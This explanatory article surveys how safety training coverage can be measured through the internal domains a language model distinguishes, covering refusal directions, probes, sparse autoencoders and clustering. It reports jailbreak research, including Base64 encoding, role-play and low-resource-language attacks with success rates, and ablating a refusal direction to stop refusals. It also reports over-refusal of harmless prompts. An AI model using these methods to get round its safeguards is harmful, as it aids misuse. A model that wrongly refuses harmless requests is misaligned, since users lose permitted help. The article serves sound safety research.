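# Measuring safety training coverage by the domains a language model itself distinguishes

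## Safety training and the question of what it covers

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. It usually comes late in development, after the model has processed trillions of words and can handle many languages, formats and subjects. The safety examples are far fewer, and most are in English. Developers sort them by type of harm, such as weapons, fraud or harassment. The model also sorts its inputs, in the numbers it computes while reading, but its categories may not match the developers'. It may separate some kinds of input from everything in the safety data. Researchers have tested whether refusal still works on such inputs, using encoded text, languages with little written material online, and measurements taken inside the model.

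### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and safety training is normally part of this stage.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. The developer collects prompts with suitable answers attached, and training makes each token of those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, training minimizes

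$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. There is nothing about safety in the formula. The model learns to refuse because some of the prompts are harmful and their answers are refusals. Surprisingly few may be enough: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

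In preference training, the developer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is usually a refusal, and for a harmless prompt, it is one that helps. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic check or another model scores them.

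Few companies publish the data behind these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the Instruct versions of the model, the team then used 2,152,112 prompts with example answers, of which 110,295 (about 5%) were safety prompts. The preference data included 26,671 safety prompts out of 259,922, or about 10%. Even if each safety prompt and its example answer were a thousand tokens long, together they would equal only about one fifty-thousandth of the pretraining text. Not all of these prompts teach refusal, since one of the three collections they come from, described in *WildGuard* (2024), deliberately includes benign prompts alongside harmful ones.

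Safety data are narrow as well as small, partly because they are hard to make. A crawler can gather pretraining text from the web, but each safety example needs a harmful prompt, an appropriate answer and some check on both. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) lists further obstacles outside English: native speakers for such sensitive work are slow and expensive to recruit, human-written attacks rarely cover low-resource languages (those with little text in the training data), and language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts. Open safety data therefore remain heavily English. One version of Olmo complied with none of 200 harmful prompts in English but with 13.7% of their translated variants. Developers also share collections, so gaps can pass from one model to the next. For example, the Olmo 3 team reused safety prompts from an earlier model, Tülu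 3, for the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

### Mismatched generalization

The idea that this difference in breadth causes failures goes back to the first year of ChatGPT, when users were trading "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt can set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by demanding that the answer open with an enthusiastic phrase. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a kind of input that its safety training never included. It then answers competently instead of refusing.

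Their main example was Base64, a standard way of rewriting any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The string looks like gibberish, but anyone can decode it. Large models learn Base64 during pretraining because the web contains plenty of it. Safety data probably contain very little, so Base64 requests would be out-of-distribution for safety training but in-distribution for pretraining.

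Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labeled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They then ran the three strongest methods on 317 more prompts, generated by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. For each of the 32 original prompts, at least one method succeeded against each model. On the larger set, at least one of the three strongest methods worked for 96% of prompts on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

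Those headline numbers reflect both explanations, because the best attacks combined encoding with tricks that exploit competing objectives. The results for Base64 alone are a better measure of mismatched generalization, and they are much lower. The table gives the share of the 32 prompts that each model answered.

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% | 3% |
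| Encoded request, encoded answer | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| Encoded request only | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded answer only | 6% | 3% | 0% |

The GPT-3.5 column fits the hypothesis well. That model mostly could not read Base64 (91% of its responses to the full Base64 attack were unclear), so it had no capability for the safety training to leave uncovered. The third row, where only the request was in Base64, fits less well because GPT-4 refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%. Either refusal had spread considerably to encoded text, or the models were refusing anything that looked odd. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot confirm that Base64 was missing from the safety data, because both companies kept their data private. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had only indirect confirmation of their hypotheses.

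They also found that Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. The model refused a harmless control prompt in the same role-play format too, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The training had apparently made it refuse role-play prompts whether or not they were harmful, while giving it little protection against other attacks.

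All three models are long obsolete, and some developers no longer wait until the end of training to address safety. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), for instance, studies safety interventions during pretraining. The hypothesis is still relevant because it applies to any model whose safety data cover less than the model can do. To test it properly, researchers need the training data and a way to see what the model computes.

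### Looking inside the model

A model processes text through a stack of layers. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token, called the activation at that layer and position. When Qwen3-8B reads a question about invoices, the activation at the last token after layer 20 is one point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways tend to have activations that are close together in this space.

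The simplest way to find out whether activations carry some distinction is to compare averages. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and write $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ for the activation that prompt $x$ produces at layer $\ell$ and some fixed position. The difference of means is

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h^{(\ell)}(x).$$

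Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmful prompts averaging (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The direction would be (2, 0), since the averages differ only in the first number. A prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activation lies along this direction, $h^{(\ell)}(x) \cdot r^{(\ell)} / \lVert r^{(\ell)} \rVert$. A new prompt at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5, closer to the harmful average of 3 than to the harmless average of 1.

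*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) showed that a direction in a model's activations can control its behavior. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, subtracting one such direction from the activations largely stopped the model refusing harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These interventions make the finding persuasive, because two groups of prompts can differ along a direction that has no effect on the output.

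*Minionese* (2026) points out that the original demonstration was in English, and describes follow-up research that found families of directions that can produce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. However, steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal).

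A linear probe finds a direction by learning to classify. It computes $\sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is used as a probability. A probe trained on phishing requests and everyday requests can estimate the probability that a new prompt is about phishing. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained one probe for each of 55 named subtypes of harm and reports high accuracy on held-out prompts. With only ten prompts per subtype, though, a probe could do well by picking up vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) supports this concern, since its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful.

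Difference of means and probes both need someone to choose the groups in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. One feature might be active only on text about billing, and another only on strings of Base64. For Qwen3-8B, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries of about 65,000 features, sixteen times the number of dimensions in the activation, with 50 or 100 active at a time. Most of the autoencoders in that release were trained on activations from models before post-training, so their features reflect distinctions that pretraining produced. *Mood Matters* (2026) cautions that not every feature has a meaning people can identify.

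### One name for different directions

Papers use the term "refusal direction" for different things. Many follow Arditi and colleagues in using it for the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, though "harmfulness direction" is the more natural name, because the two groups were chosen to differ in harm. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average for 450 harmless prompts from the average for 450 harmful ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, use both names and tie them to different positions in the prompt.

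| Work | Groups compared | Position | Name used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | After the user's text | Refusal direction |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Harmful and harmless | Last token | Refusal direction |
| *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Refused and not refused | At or near the end of the prompt | Refusal direction |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful and harmless | Last token of the user's text | Harmfulness direction |

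Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's text to close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's text group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last marker group by whether the model will refuse.

How far the two directions diverge depends on the model and the layer. Researchers measure this with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.16 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. It also found that refusal tracked harm in two of the four models it examined and moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A result about "the refusal direction" in one model therefore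 needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

### Human categories and the model's own

Developers plan safety data with a human taxonomy, a list of categories drawn up by people. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a typical one, with 11 categories of harm and five subcategories in each. OpenAI assigns its safety prompts to harm categories, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that more than half of them fall under one category, "Illicit". Such lists are useful for policy because they correspond to what a company wants its model to refuse, but their categories can overlap. In the 11-category list, "weapons" comes under illegal activity and "weapon making" under physical harm.

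The larger difficulty is that these categories mostly describe topics. A fraud request in English and the same request in Base64 belong under the same heading, but the model's activations for them may be far apart. The model may also barely distinguish between two of the headings. A domain is a group of inputs whose activations are separate from those of other inputs, whether or not people have a name for the group. Safety data cover a domain if some training examples fall within it, and coverage is the share of safety-relevant domains that the data cover. A developer can therefore include examples under every heading in a taxonomy and still have poor coverage.

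High coverage would not prove that a model is safe, however. Coverage measures whether the training examples reach a domain, the harmfulness score is meant to capture whether the model's activations show that it recognizes harm there, and the model's behavior shows whether it refuses. Any of these three can be true of a domain without the others.

The best evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate comes from Zhao and colleagues. When a model wrongly accepted harmful requests, its activations at the last token of the user's text still grouped with those for other harmful requests. They also appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing a harmless prompt's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction, which can make the model refuse, generally left the answer at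 no. Whether the training data includes a domain is also separate from whether training changes behavior there. A few examples in a domain may be too few to change behavior, and refusal learned elsewhere may spread to a domain that the data doesn't include. Such spread is one possible explanation for how often GPT-4 and Claude refused encoded requests in 2023.

One user might ask for help defrauding a company with false invoices, and another might make the harmless request for help spotting them. Both requests concern the same topic and use much the same vocabulary. Each could be written in plain English, in a low-resource language such as Zulu, or in Base64. All three versions of the harmful request fall under fraud in a human taxonomy, but the model may place them in three different domains, and perhaps only the English one contains any safety examples.

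If the model answers the harmful request in Zulu, the refusal rate alone doesn't show why. A low harmfulness score would suggest that the model failed to recognize the harm, and a high score that it recognized the harm but didn't refuse. The harmless versions are needed because a model that refuses everything in Base64 does perfectly on the harmful prompt but is useless on the harmless one. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on matched harmless ones, is zero for such a model. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which defines the measure, notes that Wei and colleagues ran a harmless control beside every attack, but it was a single prompt, and they scored it for whether the model could do the task, not for whether it refused.

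## Finding the domains a model distinguishes

A model may separate its inputs by language, topic, the task the user sets, or something nobody has named, so a developer cannot assume that it puts fraud requests in English, Zulu and Base64 into three separate domains. To find out which domains a model distinguishes, researchers cluster activations without labels, fit a direction or probe for each category they suspect, or list the sparse autoencoder features that are active. Each method requires them to choose a layer, a token position and a number of groups, and the domains they find depend on those choices.

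### Clustering activations without labels

Clustering needs no categories in advance, so it can turn up domains that have no name. A typical procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect prompts that vary in every respect that might matter, such as topic, language, format and task.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save its activation at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over all tokens.
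3. Scale the activations to equal length and compress them to perhaps 20 dimensions.
4. Choose a number of groups, $k$, and run a clustering algorithm. The most common one, k-means, starts with $k$ arbitrary centers, assigns each activation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
5. Read the prompts in each group to see what they have in common.

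Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, showed that this works on ordinary text. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and fitted a Gaussian mixture, a relative of k-means that lets a sentence belong partly to several groups. Then they labeled each group with its most common source and measured purity, the share of sentences that matched their group's label. With five groups, purity was 87.7% for BERT-base and 53.7% for an older method that gives every word a fixed list of numbers.

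Many of the mismatches made sense. A subtitle about a high priest was grouped with the Koran, and a legal sentence about viruses was grouped with the medical texts. Aharoni and Goldberg concluded that a text's source is too crude a definition of its domain. Other mismatches came from superficial features, such as numbers, which appeared in 340 of the 597 sentences wrongly grouped with the software manuals.

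More recently, in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found that models group math problems by method of solution, such as checking cases one by one, more than by topic, such as algebra or probability. They had eight open models solve 3,800 problems from five collections, recorded how strongly each part of a model responded while it wrote its solution, and clustered those records. A set of problems balanced by topic could therefore be badly unbalanced by method. Similarly, safety data balanced by type of harm could be badly unbalanced across the groups a model distinguishes.

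Goudarzi and colleagues found that in all 40 combinations of model and collection, their groups were more compact than any of 200 random groupings of the same sizes. This is weak evidence, because k-means finds compact groups even in data with no natural groups. Language models acting as judges found a shared method in 77% to 82% of the groups, against 6% to 11% of random selections from the same collection. In the most convincing test, asking for a different method on the same problem usually moved the solution to another group in seven of the eight models, while rewording the problem mostly left it in the same group.

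Aharoni and Goldberg's averaging across tokens suits BERT because each of its activations reflects the whole sentence. Chat models process text from left to right, so only the last tokens' activations can reflect the entire prompt. GPT-2, which also works from left to right, scored lower than BERT-base, at 70.3% or 37.8% depending on whether the activations were compressed first. The last token of the user's text is therefore a sensible default for a chat model. The last token before the answer is riskier because activations there vary in fewer dimensions, which may make it hard to tell apart kinds of content that are distinct within the prompt. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* estimated the effective number of dimensions, a count that gives little weight to dimensions in which activations barely vary. It was between 8 and 15 at this position in four models, and above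 33 at positions inside the text in the three models with reported figures.

The silhouette score can help with the choice of layer. For each activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, calculated it at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts set five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, deciphering, answering questions from documents, and rephrasing. The text inside the tasks ranged from innocuous to harmful. Grouped by task, the activations reached a silhouette of 0.45 at layer 12. Within a task, refused and answered prompts separated later and much less, peaking at 0.17. When the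 model wrongly refused to translate an alarming sentence, the activation stayed among the other translation prompts and did not join the harmful requests.

Some of this separation probably reflects wording, since all prompts for a task share a template. But similarly strong task clusters also appeared in a Qwen and a Gemma model. For safety data, the result suggests that "translate this threat" and "write a threat" may be in different domains, even though a human taxonomy lists both under threats.

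Researchers also use the silhouette to choose the number of groups. Goudarzi and colleagues tried every number from 5 to 12 and kept the one with the highest score. No method gives a uniquely correct answer. For the same collection of instructions, *AutoAdapt* (2026) reports 17 groups from k-means and 107 from a method that sets the number automatically. Both methods used activations from a small separate model, so the groups may not match the domains that the model in training distinguishes. If the groups are too coarse, English and Zulu fraud requests may share one, and a single English example will appear to cover both. If they are too fine, trivial differences in phrasing will look like gaps in coverage.

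### Fitting a direction or probe for each category

Clustering finds whatever divides the activations most, which may have little to do with harm. A developer who suspects a particular distinction can test for it directly by collecting prompts on both sides of it and fitting a difference of means or a linear probe at each layer. The developer then chooses a layer using validation data and computes the final score on a third set of prompts. The number of groups is the number of categories the developer lists. This method cannot discover a category that nobody has named.

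In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear classifier for ten categories of harm on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,583 prompts for training and 982 for testing. All the prompts were harmful, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing harm. Its input was the activation at the last token of the prompt. A variant of their main method already used that activation to predict refusal, and they wanted to know whether it also separated kinds of harm. Of the 28 layers, numbered from 0, layer 22 did best on validation data.

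They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the category scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averaged 0.937 over the ten categories, with a low of 0.889 for harassment and a high of 0.972 for hate. Shuffling the labels lowered the average to 0.497, so the classifier was not merely fitting noise. With the correct labels, the average was already 0.903 at layer 0, so most of the information that separates the categories was available almost as soon as the model received the text, and 22 further layers added little.

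The choice between a difference of means and a learned probe becomes important as the data grow. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared the directions they produce at two token positions. With 100 examples the directions were almost the same, with cosines of 0.975 and 0.937. With 2,000 examples the cosines were only 0.32 and 0.21, and the learned probe detected harm better (an AUROC of 0.806 against 0.741 at one of the positions). A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups, while a probe can give the most weight to whatever separates them best. This makes the probe more accurate but also more likely to rely on a shortcut, such as a telltale word.

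The comparison prompts also determine what a direction means. If all the fraud prompts are about invoices and the harmless ones are about gardening, the direction will partly represent invoices. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* addresses this with 100 matched pairs for each of its 11 categories. One pair asks for a fake invoice scheme and for a clean invoice process. The researchers then removed from each category's direction $v_c$ the part that lies along a general harmfulness direction $v_g$:

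$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g,$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. What remains, the category residual, is specific to fraud, say, and perpendicular to harm in general.

Comparing directions shows how a model relates different harms. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace did this for seven categories at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B. They used layer 15 throughout because a general harmfulness direction worked best there in the finished model. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed close together. Privacy violations stayed furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between. The categories were thus related but distinct, and their arrangement changed little after the first part of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat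 closer to general harm, but the gaps remained.

There are two reasons to interpret this arrangement cautiously. First, Maruyama and Pace subtracted the same average of harmless prompts from every category, and those prompts came from a different dataset, so part of what the seven directions share may be the difference between the two datasets. Second, a rough version of the arrangement was visible at the very start of training, before the model could have learned anything about harm.

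*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applies the same method to 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities, of questions too vague to answer, and of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each type, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that call for that kind of refusal and 32 benign ones. They used separate data to choose the layer and token, which for Gemma-2-9B were layer 20 and a marker just before the answer. Most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions formed two broad groups, one for safety and policy refusals and one for refusals due to missing abilities or information.

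### Listing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate groups ready-made, since each feature is active on some inputs and not on others. To find the features associated with toxic text, a researcher runs labeled examples through the model and computes for each feature $f$

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ active} \mid \text{clean}).$$

A feature active on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones would score 0.65. The researcher ranks the features by score and keeps the top few.

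The *Qwen-Scope* team did this for two Qwen3 models with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages. They counted a feature as active if it responded to any token, which suits insults because they can appear anywhere in a text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* instead used the token just before the answer, because it studied the decision to refuse. The *Qwen-Scope* team found that the best layers for toxicity were in the middle and later part of the model, and that a handful of features was enough. Flagging an English text whenever any selected feature was active gave an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1).

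The team then compared the top ten toxicity features for each pair of languages. More closely related languages shared more features, especially European ones, and the overlap was higher in the middle layers than near the input or output. Features found in English also detected toxicity in many other languages. These models appear to have partly overlapping domains for toxic text in different languages, rather than one universal domain or 13 separate ones. The result may not carry over to safety training, because an insult is different from a request for help with a crime. The kinds of toxicity in the texts may also differ by language, which would reduce the overlap.

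The dictionary size corresponds to $k$, the number of groups. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) deliberately uses a small dictionary so that the autoencoder acts as a clustering method. The 65,000 features available for Qwen3-8B are too many to treat each one as a domain. Researchers can instead use labels to select the relevant features, as for toxicity, or count active features across a whole dataset, which is the basis of *Qwen-Scope*'s coverage measure.

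### What a model encodes and what its refusal uses

A model may distinguish French from Italian and still refuse in the same way in both languages. Clusters, probes and feature lists show only that the model's activations contain a distinction. To find out whether refusal depends on it, researchers have to alter it in the activations and measure whether refusal changes, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction.

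Ablation subtracts a direction from the activation $h$, replacing it with $h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Steering adds the direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha\hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Patching copies part of the activation from one prompt into the model's processing of another. The results of these interventions can contradict those of a probe. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba, a language model without the attention mechanism used by transformers, and found that harm was easy to detect in one internal quantity but that the model did not control its refusals there.

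Steering with the directions for the 11 types of refusal had similar effects, but ablating (removing) them had different effects. The similarity under steering may mean little, because in Gemma every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones, which left almost no room for differences. The table shows how many refusals of harmful prompts disappeared after the researchers ablated a direction.

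| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction for a single type of refusal (range over 11) | 1–74% | 14–39% | 0–14% |
| Direction from a mixture of all 11 types | 87% | 70% | 81% |

The mixed direction worked far better than most of the individual ones, which suggests that the types share a common component that no single type captures well. Sparse autoencoder features support this, since a small core of features is active across the types and many others are specific to one or a few. However, the paper is not entirely consistent about the direction for ordinary safety refusals. It describes a test in which removing this direction eliminated most safety refusals, but in the experiment behind the table, removing it eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals.

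Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the effects of features to separate those for harm from those for refusal. For each of seven categories of harm, they selected the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Seven features were common to every category in Gemma, and ten were in Llama. Suppressing the common features made the models comply with harmful requests more often than suppressing the features specific to one category, even for requests in that category. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect.

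Yeo and colleagues suggest that the specific features represent ideas such as violence or drugs and activate the common features, which then produce the refusal. An intervention on harm features supports this. It lowered the probability that the answer began with "I", as in "I cannot", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features.

The gap between recognizing harm and refusing it also varies by category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* steered three models along its category residuals while they processed harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of prompts that the model called potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but led it to refuse only 1.0% of the prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised the share called harmful by 5.1 points, but led the model to refuse 7.1%.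 The ranking of categories was more consistent across models for judgments of harm than for refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* has the most detailed test of what refusal depends on. The paper first identifies a set of directions in OLMo-3 that represent moral content, using stories and ethical scenarios. The test then uses 42 pairs of closely matched requests on which the model's moral judgment differs. For each pair, it measures how far copying part of the activation from one request to the other moves the model's internal signals for refusal and for moral judgment, as a share of the effect of copying the whole activation.

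| Number of moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept increasing the effect on judgment, while the effect on refusal leveled off. Copying a single harmfulness direction moved refusal by 0.33, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions together. About 76% of what drove the difference in refusal lay outside the moral directions. OLMo-3 appears to base its refusals on a narrow harm signal, without using most of its moral knowledge.

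This evidence is strong for one model at most. The confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal, estimated from 42 pairs, includes zero, although the leveling-off appeared in both batches. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so there was little refusal to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content moved refusal by 0.85 and judgment by 0.79, while the harmfulness direction alone moved refusal by 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the single harm direction, but the sample was too small to estimate how much more. The evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

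*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the dimensions in which activations vary most for harmful prompts overlap with those for mathematics problems. In some cases, two sets of harmful prompts overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics problems. This appears to contradict the idea of a separate harm signal, but both can be true if that signal accounts for little of the total variation. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth of dimensions by variance. Clustering can miss such a signal too, because compressing activations before running k-means keeps the dimensions with the most variation and may discard the ones that refusal depends on.

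The distinctions that matter most for safety coverage are those that change refusal. If a model encodes the difference between two domains but that difference doesn't affect its refusals, training examples from one domain may well be enough for both. If the difference weakens the harm signal, or the link from that signal to refusal, each domain probably needs its own examples. Experiments by Maskey and colleagues suggest that the user's task is a difference of the second kind, at least for wrongful refusals, though the study had only 48 of these. Removing one general refusal direction reduced wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the intervention to the task eliminated wrongful refusals but still reduced correct ones to 30%, a heavy loss.

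### How the procedures mislead

The most common mistake is to take a detector of vocabulary for a detector of harm. Maruyama and Pace's directions scored an AUROC of about 0.9 on a model close to random initialization, because harmful and harmless prompts used different words and even an untrained network gives different words different activations. When the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts, the score at early stages of training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but by the end of training it was high again. The high final score on the reworded prompts shows that the finished model encodes something beyond vocabulary, which the score on the original prompts could not have shown.

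A probe may also learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested for this by measuring how well its probes distinguished two collections of harmless prompts. The layer 8 probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.866 but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it mostly detected topic or origin. The layer 16 probe did detect harm, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it could also partly distinguish the harmless collections (0.792). Maskey and colleagues give a similar warning about their probe for types of refusal, which was highly accurate from the first layer, probably because the types came from different datasets.

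Testing on prompts written by other people exposes some of this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and harmless ones that sound similar. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for a classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, which other researchers built with a different method, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. The probes still did better, but in one model by only 0.029.

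Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features can also mislead. A language model usually writes them from a few texts that activate the feature most, and Yeo and colleagues avoided relying on them because they may not match what the feature does. In Howard and colleagues' study, one feature was described as "broad unsafe or abusive request" based on examples at the end of the prompt, but its description based on examples in the answer was about cautious or refusing openings. Someone who saw only one description would have classified the feature under harm or refusal, depending on which they saw. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise found features whose descriptions concerned harm with one dataset and the model's abilities with another.

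Naming clusters from an existing list can also hide new domains. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered prompts from safety tests without using labels, then had GPT-4 name the clusters from an existing list of harms. GPT-4 could answer "Other" when nothing on the list fitted, but it never did, so any cluster that represented something new would have received a familiar name.

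Results also change with the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) found that harm-related features at layer 3 responded weakly and about equally to malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. At layer 7 they responded most to drugs and phishing, and at layer 11 to phishing. A developer looking only at layer 7 might conclude that the model does not represent disinformation as a distinct domain. Some distinctions are more consistent across layers. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) shows school and university subjects in separate clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19, though it relies on two-dimensional plots and does not measure the separation.

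Further training can also move a direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that post-training rotated the harmfulness direction in Gemma-3 by 73 degrees. Applying the old direction to the new model lowered AUROC by only 0.057, but at a threshold where 1% of harmless prompts triggered a false alarm, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. A direction fitted to the new model worked well again, so the model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the drop came from measuring with an outdated direction.

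### A checklist for accepting a domain

Suppose a cluster appears to contain requests in Zulu. Before treating it as a domain, a developer can run four checks:

1. *Held-out data from another source.* New Zulu prompts, written by other people for another purpose, should fall into the same group. The scores for self-harm in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) show how much the source can matter. A probe on Gemma-3-4B scored 0.969 on one collection of posts and 0.817 on another, where it often missed figurative language.
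2. *Matched wording.* The comparison prompts should differ only in the property of interest, and a classifier that sees only the text should do badly on them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* used prompts on which such a classifier scored 0.54, close to guessing, while the probe could still detect harm. For languages the words inevitably differ, so the best available match is a translation of the same request, with harmful and harmless versions in both languages.
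3. *Stability.* The group should reappear at neighboring layers, with a somewhat different number of clusters and with a new sample of prompts. Rewording should rarely move a prompt out of it. Goudarzi and colleagues required at least 70% of reworded problems to stay in the same group. After any further training, the developer should fit the groups or directions again before comparing them.
4. *A causal effect.* Moving activations from the English group toward the Zulu group should change what the model does, and moving them equally far in random directions should not. If the change affects refusal of harmful requests, the boundary matters for safety training. If it affects only the language of the answer, the domain is real but refusal may not depend on it.

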